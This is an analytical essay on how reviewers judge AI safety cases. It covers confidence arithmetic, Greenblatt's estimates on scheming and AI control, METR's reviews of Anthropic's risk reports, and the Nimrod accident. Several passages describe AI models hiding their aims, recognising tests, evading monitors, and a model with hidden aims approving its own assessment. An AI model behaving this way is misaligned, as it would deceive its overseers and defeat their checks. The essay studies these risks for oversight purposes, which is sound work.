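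For advanced AI, that estimate is mostly guesswork. A reviewer can instead start from a limit on the risk and work backwards. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the risk would be 10% if the claim the argument depends on were false, the chance that the claim is false has to be below about 0.9%. The reviewer can then ask whether the evidence justifies 99% confidence in the claim. Ord and colleagues did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

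When an argument puts the risk very low, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. A more troubling objection is that any argument might be wrong, so no safety case could ever be good enough. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first.

One safety case without a failure probability comes from physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. They concluded only that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever", and gave three arguments. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they could be dangerous only by shedding their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If they could shed it, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars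 that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 claims about misalignment give less protection against such errors, because so many of them share the assumption that models cannot hide what they are doing.

### Checking the argument before scoring it

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), says that existing safety cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" with systems based on machine learning. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. A reviewer checks the logic, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), weighs the evidence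 and states what doubt remains.

In the example of the coding agent that might switch off its logging, the developer has measured that the agent left logging on throughout 30,000 test tasks. The developer wants to draw a more useful conclusion, that the agent will leave logging on in real use. This follows only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write this condition down as a "side-claim", so that each step is logically complete and the reviewer can see what to dispute.

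The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which come in three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a record of the agent switching off logging last week. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the grading program might not have recorded changes to the logging service. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The agent might have recognised that it was being tested, for instance.

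Under Assurance 2.0, until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the conclusion of the whole case. The developer can resolve a defeater by refuting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by recording it as a residual doubt and showing that the risk it leaves is negligible. Anthropic's August report listed four limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company thought. Assurance 2.0 would require the company to resolve these limitations as well as list them.

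The reviewer also asks how much the evidence adds to what people already believed. If an unsafe agent would have a 90% chance of passing the tests, a clean result raises a reviewer's confidence that the agent is safe from 90% to just 91%. A second run of the same test would add little more. An audit of the agent's permissions could add a lot, because it would not depend on whether the agent recognised that it was being tested.

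### How doubts add up

A conclusion that needs several claims to be true is usually less certain than any of them. Suppose a safety case needs five claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. However the claims are related, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, so the reviewer can be at least 75% confident in the conclusion. If the claims are independent, that confidence is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It can be as high as 95% if all the doubts concern one shared flaw, so that the claims are either all true or all false.

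The arithmetic is very different if any one of the five claims would be enough to keep the system safe.

| What the conclusion needs | Guaranteed confidence | If the claims are independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Any one of the five | 95% | 99.99997% | 95% |

Assuming independence makes little difference when an argument rests on five necessary claims, but it cuts the doubt from 1 in 20 to about 3 in 10 million when the argument rests on five backup safeguards. A reviewer should therefore find out whether a developer's claims are all necessary or back each other up. If they are backups, the claim that they would fail for different reasons needs more evidence than any single safeguard does.

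### Trying the method on a cyber safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model could not give cyberattackers dangerous help. Feakins and colleagues later criticised the template for going straight from evidence to a claim of no risk from novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues had filled in some of the missing argument. In their hypothetical version, the company would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, before the damage exceeded $1 billion.

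The seven-day limit depends on three claims: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more day. Each claim has its own evidence and side-claim, and a further side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps. That makes three items of evidence and four side-claims, and all seven are necessary.

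Barrett and colleagues gave each of the seven elements a made-up probability between 60% and 90%, so the results don't describe any real company. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day limit. The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Reaching 95% confidence in the limit would require a probability of about 99.3% for each element. A full safety case is much larger, and with 70 necessary elements each would need 99.93%.

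The calculation was more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters. The first was that new types of attack have gone undetected for weeks, and the second was that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. The team also guessed that the first would take less effort to investigate, so a company with limited staff should start there. That ranking could hold even if all the percentages were somewhat wrong.

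The team also tried to estimate how likely the template's own defeaters were to be true. Lacking human experts, it used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies produced estimates, then revised them using a summary of each other's answers, for up to five rounds. The resulting estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme and get around the extra training meant to bring out their abilities.

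Barrett and colleagues first tested this panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, where its probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. But those questions were about public events, while the defeaters concern how AI companies and attackers behave. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, so the estimates are reproducible, but they may still be inaccurate because fifty copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

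Several difficulties would remain even with better experts. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and it has no procedure for assessing the risk that a residual doubt leaves. That risk is hard to assess, as the cyber case shows. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has invented. If the monitoring is imperfect, someone has to estimate the harm from whichever of those unknown attacks it would miss.

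A thorough case can also score worse than a careless one. In both calculations, every added claim that is less than certain lowers the score, so a developer could raise the score by leaving out an awkward assumption. The assumption would be just as likely to be false, but the reviewer would no longer see it.

### Whether formulas for confidence can be trusted

Researchers have proposed many other formulas for combining confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review done for NASA, covers twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, which link uncertain claims by conditional probabilities. Six used related theories that separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used a weighted average. The proposers usually supported their method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer.

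Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce those examples and then looked for inputs, often small variations on the originals, that gave an implausible answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. One counterexample shows that a plausible example is not enough to support a method, though it does not prove that the method is usually wrong. They concluded that the methods needed controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was safe to use.

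A reasonable-looking formula can give the wrong level of confidence. One of the Bayesian proposals treats confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. Suppose an engineer is sure that the proof is right and equally sure that the specification is wrong. The software will reliably do the wrong thing, but an average with equal weights gives 50% confidence that the computation is correct. The equivalent mistake in an AI safety case would be to let excellent test scores make up for a monitor that does not work.

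Bloomfield and Rushby originally replied that Assurance 2.0 should avoid such results because reviewers calculate a probability only after checking that the argument is sound, and because the calculations are deliberately pessimistic. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low confidence for almost any large argument and largely ignore its structure. Their new method treats claims differently depending on their purpose in the argument. For instance, two claims may cover different circumstances, or they may support the same conclusion in different ways, in which case confidence can rise.

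Barrett and colleagues used the older calculations, so this change affects how to read the results for the cyber case. The 99.3% requirement still applies to seven claims that are all necessary, but not to safety cases in general. A developer could avoid it by adding independent backups.

Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. That removes one objection, but it does not supply the experimental or historical evidence that the NASA review asked for. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for confidence and one had a positive view.

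Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points, and they put logic and the search for defeaters first. A reviewer of an AI safety case can reasonably do the same, and should be suspicious of a developer that reports "87% confidence" in its conclusion without listing the doubts that account for the other 13%.

### How far the evidence on scheming could go

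For some claims, even very good evidence may leave too much doubt. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made this argument in early 2025 about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who train and oversee it. He was writing about future AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. A developer of such AI could no longer argue that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. That argument was the main reason outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's "low" rating in 2026.

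Greenblatt uses "high assurance" to mean a thorough argument that an AI company will create less than about a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He considers scheming fairly likely before anyone looks at the evidence. If the AI's design made hidden reasoning difficult, experiments with deliberately misaligned models were reassuring, and the AI behaved well, he might lower his probability of scheming to about 3%. He gives only a 15% chance that the evidence will be that favourable.

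To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need a further argument with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. In other words, the new evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if the AI were safe as if it were dangerous. The arithmetic uses odds. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. Dividing by 13 gives 0.0024, which is a probability of 0.24%. (The exact ratio needed is 12.3, so Greenblatt rounded up slightly.)

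He thinks the best hope for this further argument is AI control, meaning safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the AI were scheming. But he sees a 40% chance that the company couldn't reduce risk even tenfold without becoming uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it couldn't reduce risk fourfold without becoming so.

| Further reduction in the odds | Remaining risk, starting from 3% | Below 0.25%? | Below 1%? |
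|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | No | No |
| Fourfold | 0.77% | No | Yes |
| Tenfold | 0.31% | No | Yes |
| Thirteenfold | 0.24% | Yes | Yes |

The target matters a great deal. Greenblatt chose 0.25% as his guess at a risk that would be roughly acceptable without delaying development to reduce it further, after weighing it against such things as the lives AI might save. He has some sympathy for 1%, which would require only a fourfold reduction. But the target has to cover other dangers besides scheming, including theft of the AI and people using it to seize power. If scheming could account for only half of the 0.25%, the ratio needed would rise to about 25 to 1.

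Greenblatt's conclusion also depends heavily on his personal judgement of how likely scheming is, which other people can reasonably dispute. He expects that other respected experts might be two to four times as optimistic as he is and still be unable to rule out scheming, which may be true if they consider only the evidence about scheming. But an expert four times as optimistic would start from 0.75% and need a ratio of only 3 to 1, and Greenblatt himself thinks a fourfold reduction from control is probably feasible.

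He gives less than a 20% chance that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases if they build such AI within four years. Using earlier AI to speed up safety research might add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from AI powerful enough to need its own high-assurance case, since it might sabotage the research.

High assurance of safety can be unlikely even when disaster is also unlikely. Greenblatt points out that people could believe there is an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem and still be unable to find out whether it is. A developer in that position could honestly call its AI "probably safe" but not "very low risk", and running more tests that a scheming AI could pass would not change that.

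### What safety engineers would change

Greenblatt has also argued that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues agree with much of his criticism, but they think it applies to the way AI researchers use safety cases. They argue that in established practice, engineers use a safety case to bring that evidence together. In their March 2026 critique, they object that AI safety cases start too late and leave out several standard methods.

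Safety engineers begin by agreeing on which possible sources of harm count as hazards. Feakins and colleagues find that it is unclear what counts as a hazard for AI. Researchers often consider only harms above some threshold, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If training has given a model the wrong goal, it is hard to say whether that is a hazard before anyone can foresee it causing a disaster that large. An engineer would list the goal as a hazard straight away and then assess how likely and how severe the harm could be.

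The engineers would keep this list in a hazard log, which records what people have done about each hazard and what they still have to do. They first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the UK, the remaining risk must usually be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth.

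Feakins and colleagues give an example about chemical and biological weapons. A model learns dangerous facts from its training data, which are too extensive for developers to remove every such fact. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner may have to accept this side effect.

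Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They would give more weight to how a company is run. They suggest that arguments about a company's culture and organisation are more relevant to more capable systems, because the people running a very capable and poorly understood system have to be especially careful. Researchers at AISI had implied that such arguments were relevant mainly to less capable systems.

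These methods would give a reviewer more to check. A hazard log would show when the developer first learned of a problem, which solutions it rejected and who accepted the remaining risk. A known incident missing from the log would itself be a defeater. Evidence from development could also support the conclusion independently of the final tests. For example, if the developer had removed a dangerous subject from the training data, that would be a reason to expect the model to contain little information about it, even if the model could detect every test.

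It is less clear how much this would help with scheming. Feakins and colleagues include a sample argument about deceptive models, but they build it from existing AI safety research, and nobody yet knows which training decisions reliably prevent scheming. They also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive detailed safety requirements. A complete hazard log would show a reviewer that the developer had taken scheming seriously at every stage, but it would provide the 13 to 1 evidence that Greenblatt thinks is missing only if some of the measures in it had been shown to work on models that were actually trying to deceive their developers.

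## What outside review adds

Most people who judge a risk report see only the public version and cannot question the people who wrote it. An outside reviewer may be able to see more and ask questions. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was as small as Anthropic claimed, or at least low, but its opinion of the supporting evidence varied widely.

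METR's five agreements in a row with Anthropic could mean that Anthropic was right every time, or that METR is a reviewer that rarely disagrees. The reasons METR gave help distinguish between these explanations, because they show what it relied on and what would have changed its mind.

### How METR marks a risk report

In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR rated 16 claims, from the overall conclusion down to the individual pathways to catastrophe, on three criteria. Adequacy of information means Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour means the reasoning supports the claim and Anthropic was realistic about how strong that reasoning is. Agreement means METR thinks the evidence strongly supports the claim, whether that evidence comes from the report or elsewhere, so METR can agree with a claim that Anthropic argued badly.

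METR used three grades for information and rigour. "Sufficient" means METR found minor issues at most. "Non-critical" means it found a significant issue but still accepts the report's main conclusion. "Critical" means an issue is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with that conclusion. Five of the 16 claims show how the marks can differ.

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
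|---|---|---|---|
| It contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It adds little risk by sabotaging particular safety research | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

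None of the 16 claims received a "critical" mark. METR also graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, again according to how much it threatened the conclusion. An argument can therefore fail completely and still count as a minor issue. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick the model as a sign of its limited abilities. METR thought this was barely evidence, but it called the issue minor because Anthropic had better evidence for the same claim. Someone who counts the issues in a review should also check which claims they affect.

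### What changed under questioning

Anthropic gave METR a draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, and METR published its review on 28 October. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 had been dropped, many of them because Anthropic revised its report.

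METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a factual error. METR had sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

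Readers of the public report could not have found this error, and the staff who filled in the checklist apparently did not know about it. The error also affected the argument, because a model penalised for revealing a bad aim may stop writing it down and keep acting on it. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing something like this by "instinct". This was one of the three significant issues in the published review. The second was that the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic believed, without writing that down. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, given the company's actual precautions.

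METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which mattered for ruling out a sudden jump in ability. It acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

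An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the pilot, and Bowman and colleagues released that review and METR's with the report. METR had seen a draft of the internal review, so the two were not fully independent.

### A true conclusion and a supported one

The next two reviews show that a risk report can reach a conclusion the reviewer accepts without giving good enough reasons for it.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that there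 might be more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A few weeks without a major incident are not strong evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model had a 20% chance of causing a visible major incident in that time, and a safe model had no chance. The absence of an incident would then reduce the odds that the model was dangerous by only a fifth. More importantly, nobody has this evidence before a release. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show that Anthropic had a good enough argument when it decided to release the model.

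The May 2026 review was more critical. METR found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish" that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

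Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of 16 technical staff. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Using 15 answers raises the limit only to 18%, but the mistake suggests that nobody had checked the figures carefully. METR also objected more broadly that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, well before it could do all of the work.

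A conclusion can be true without being supported, and whether that matters depends on what the reader has to decide. The May review offers some reassurance that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous, but not that Anthropic's methods would have identified a dangerous model. A regulator will usually care more about the methods, because the company will use similar ones on its next model, which will have no record of public use when the decision is made.

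Anthropic planned to revise both of these reports in response to METR's comments, so METR wrote two reviews of each, one of the original and one of the expected revision. METR recommends reading the review of the original. This is better than its practice in 2025, when it published detailed comments only on the final version. A revised report may be more accurate, but the original shows more about how well the company reasons on its own.

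In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR accepted the "low" rating for misalignment because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement in October 2025 was different, because it then thought the evidence for the most important claims was rigorous enough. This time it accepted the rating largely without relying on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, although much of the August report's argument was about them.

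In November, METR judged that the risk from automated research was low and that the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. But a reader who saw only that the risk was "low" would miss the more urgent judgement.

### Access, redaction and the right to veto

A reviewer's opinion is worth more if the reviewer has seen more of the evidence, and readers can check the opinion only if they can see the evidence too. METR's terms with Anthropic have changed on both points.

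Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review entirely on the internal version of the risk report and called their work relatively lightweight. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive other data that it had not published. METR used the same access for its companion study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

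Earlier in the year, METR had also assessed risk itself instead of evaluating a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents would act against the companies using them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, could read their reasoning, and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

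| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one interview | Anything, in a review before publication | Nothing |
| Four-company report, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Private evidence, but no control over the rest | Nothing else important to the conclusions, beyond what METR noted |
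| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The unredacted report only | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Extensive private data | Private information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The greater access made the November study harder for readers to check. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed the majority of the most informative evidence behind them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than in October, although METR had a better basis for that judgement.

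If Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might not know it existed. A veto over publication can also mislead readers even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer might tone down criticism to avoid it. There is some evidence against both worries in these cases. Jurkovic and colleagues published severe criticism, and they report that they changed only minor points after hearing from Anthropic and did not change their conclusions. METR described an informal understanding in 2025 that Anthropic would check its review for confidential information rather than approve its conclusions. But an informal understanding depends on the company's goodwill, which a company is most likely to withdraw when a review is damaging.

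The terms improved in October 2026. METR published its approach to transparency on the 14th, and in the November work it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their work before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future. The right to disclose redactions lets reviewers tell readers when a review is incomplete, although readers still cannot see the missing evidence.

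METR's 2025 review also offers a way to judge redactions. Anthropic asked METR to comment on how much it had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing was material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. It asked only for a summary of what Anthropic had removed about the differences between models, and Anthropic added some detail.

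Outside reviewers can see evidence that a company withholds from the public. In October 2026, METR saw the examples that Anthropic had withheld and got the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who judged the monitoring from the public report alone would have been too optimistic, and could not have known it without METR.

### Whether the reviewer is independent

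Anthropic commissioned these reviews and controlled METR's access to the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is not really independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants are much stricter, and would usually treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

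The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but a company that dislikes a voluntary review can choose another reviewer or none. Staffing is easier to fix, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Social ties are a problem, but they do not seem to have prevented METR from publishing harsh criticism a month after Gyges wrote. Published criticism is only part of the evidence, though, because friendly reviewers may also fail to ask questions that a hostile reviewer would have asked.

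According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A company that cites METR's agreement as an auditor's approval is therefore claiming more than METR did.

Some of METR's other work depends less on a company's account of itself. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Such tests still need the company's permission, but the reviewer produces the evidence, and the company cannot improve the result by writing a better argument. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), wider analysis and deeper access in the four-company assessment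 let METR limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also thought that regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

### Published evidence or a verdict

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that reviewers should spend most of their time checking companies' claims, because the claims are still "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Ajeya Cotra works on METR's investigations, but the essay gives her own views. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. She adds that no company's public claims cover all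 the important questions.

Cotra therefore wants outside groups to investigate those questions as scientists would, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them. They should then publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other in enough detail to try the same safety methods. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.
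- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but would gain much less than company employees from faster development.
- The public could judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could easily tell a careful one from one that was too friendly.

METR's reviews support much of this. In 2025 it raised as a minor issue that Anthropic had claimed Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but had not specified how complex. METR suggested stating how long a task the model would be unable to complete while covering its tracks, which people could have tested. However, the correction about training pressure shows that verification is already useful for some claims, because the company's staff could look up whether training had penalised certain kinds of reasoning. Calling a model "unlikely"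 to have dangerous goals is a judgement, though, and a reviewer who sees all the company's evidence can only make another one.

Publishing everything would also do harm. In 2025, Anthropic removed some details to prevent misuse and others because they were commercially sensitive, and METR agreed that the commercially sensitive ones would plausibly have helped competitors. For the November 2026 study, the company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This can be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods that speed it up adds to the danger. But the reason is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much it had to do with safety. The problem is especially hard when the risk comes from faster AI research, because the best evidence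 of how much AI speeds up research may also be the most useful to a rival.

Sharing secrets with reviewers has risks too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Disclosure rules could also discourage companies from looking for problems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a summary of a 2025 proposal, reports that METR acknowledged this danger and suggested disclosure in tiers, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Tiered disclosure would help with Cotra's second benefit if enough independent scientists were included, but the public would still have to trust the evaluators about much of the evidence.

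Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible. She offers METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in as a good example. It described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

### How far experts agree

Publishing evidence will settle fewer arguments if experts interpret it differently. In the November study, METR found that much of the material Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

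Few studies have measured how often experts agree about AI safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did so for research proposals, though not for safety cases. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs. Each pair separately discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

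Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not help overall, since researchers from separate pairs then agreed just under half the time. But when researchers said after discussion that they were strongly confident, researchers from the other pair agreed with them 68% of the time. These confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the total.

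A simple model shows what such figures could mean for a single reviewer. Suppose one proposal really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If experts choosing between two answers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 53% agreement implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement implies 80%. A majority vote of three experts would raise the 62% only to 68%. So asking a few more people for a quick opinion would add less than identifying the judgements that experts are confident about after discussion, although those judgements may simply be easier.

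Experts disagreed about roughly one in five comparisons in Baig and colleagues' final test, even though each of its 92 comparisons was one in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Agreement was 83% for the 50 comparisons that they could check more directly because another researcher had scored both proposals.

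Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, or not knowing about earlier work. A reviewer with enough time could avoid many of these. The researchers had an average of about six minutes per proposal, while METR spent more than two months on the pilot report. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. More time would probably do less to resolve those. METR's dispute with Anthropic about whether Opus 4 could pursue a hidden aim by instinct is largely a disagreement about how AI systems behave.

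The figures may not carry over to safety cases, because choosing between two research ideas is partly a matter of taste, while a flaw in an argument can be obvious to everyone once someone points it out. The sample was also only ten researchers from a small field, some of them from Constellation, where METR works. Still, the results are a reason to treat one reviewer's agreement as one informed opinion. A regulator could learn more by having two reviewers assess the same claims separately and then discuss their differences, and by publishing any that remain.

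AI models are not yet good substitutes for a second reviewer. In the same study, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models' preferences changed considerably when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. Even a more capable model would be a poor choice for that task, because the assessment considers whether Claude models have hidden aims, and a model with such aims would have a reason to approve it.

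## Telling honest qualitative argument from whitewashing

Independent review protects people only if the reviewer reads the evidence. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the independent adviser had signed it off without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

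### The Nimrod safety case

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the accident to design flaws that were up to 37 years old. A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay where fuel could collect. The fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and the duct ignited it. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic system for putting out fires.

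A safety case should have caught this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out its first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

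BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. It later classified the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate", and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the main handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there.

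In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped write the safety case, and few there knew it existed.

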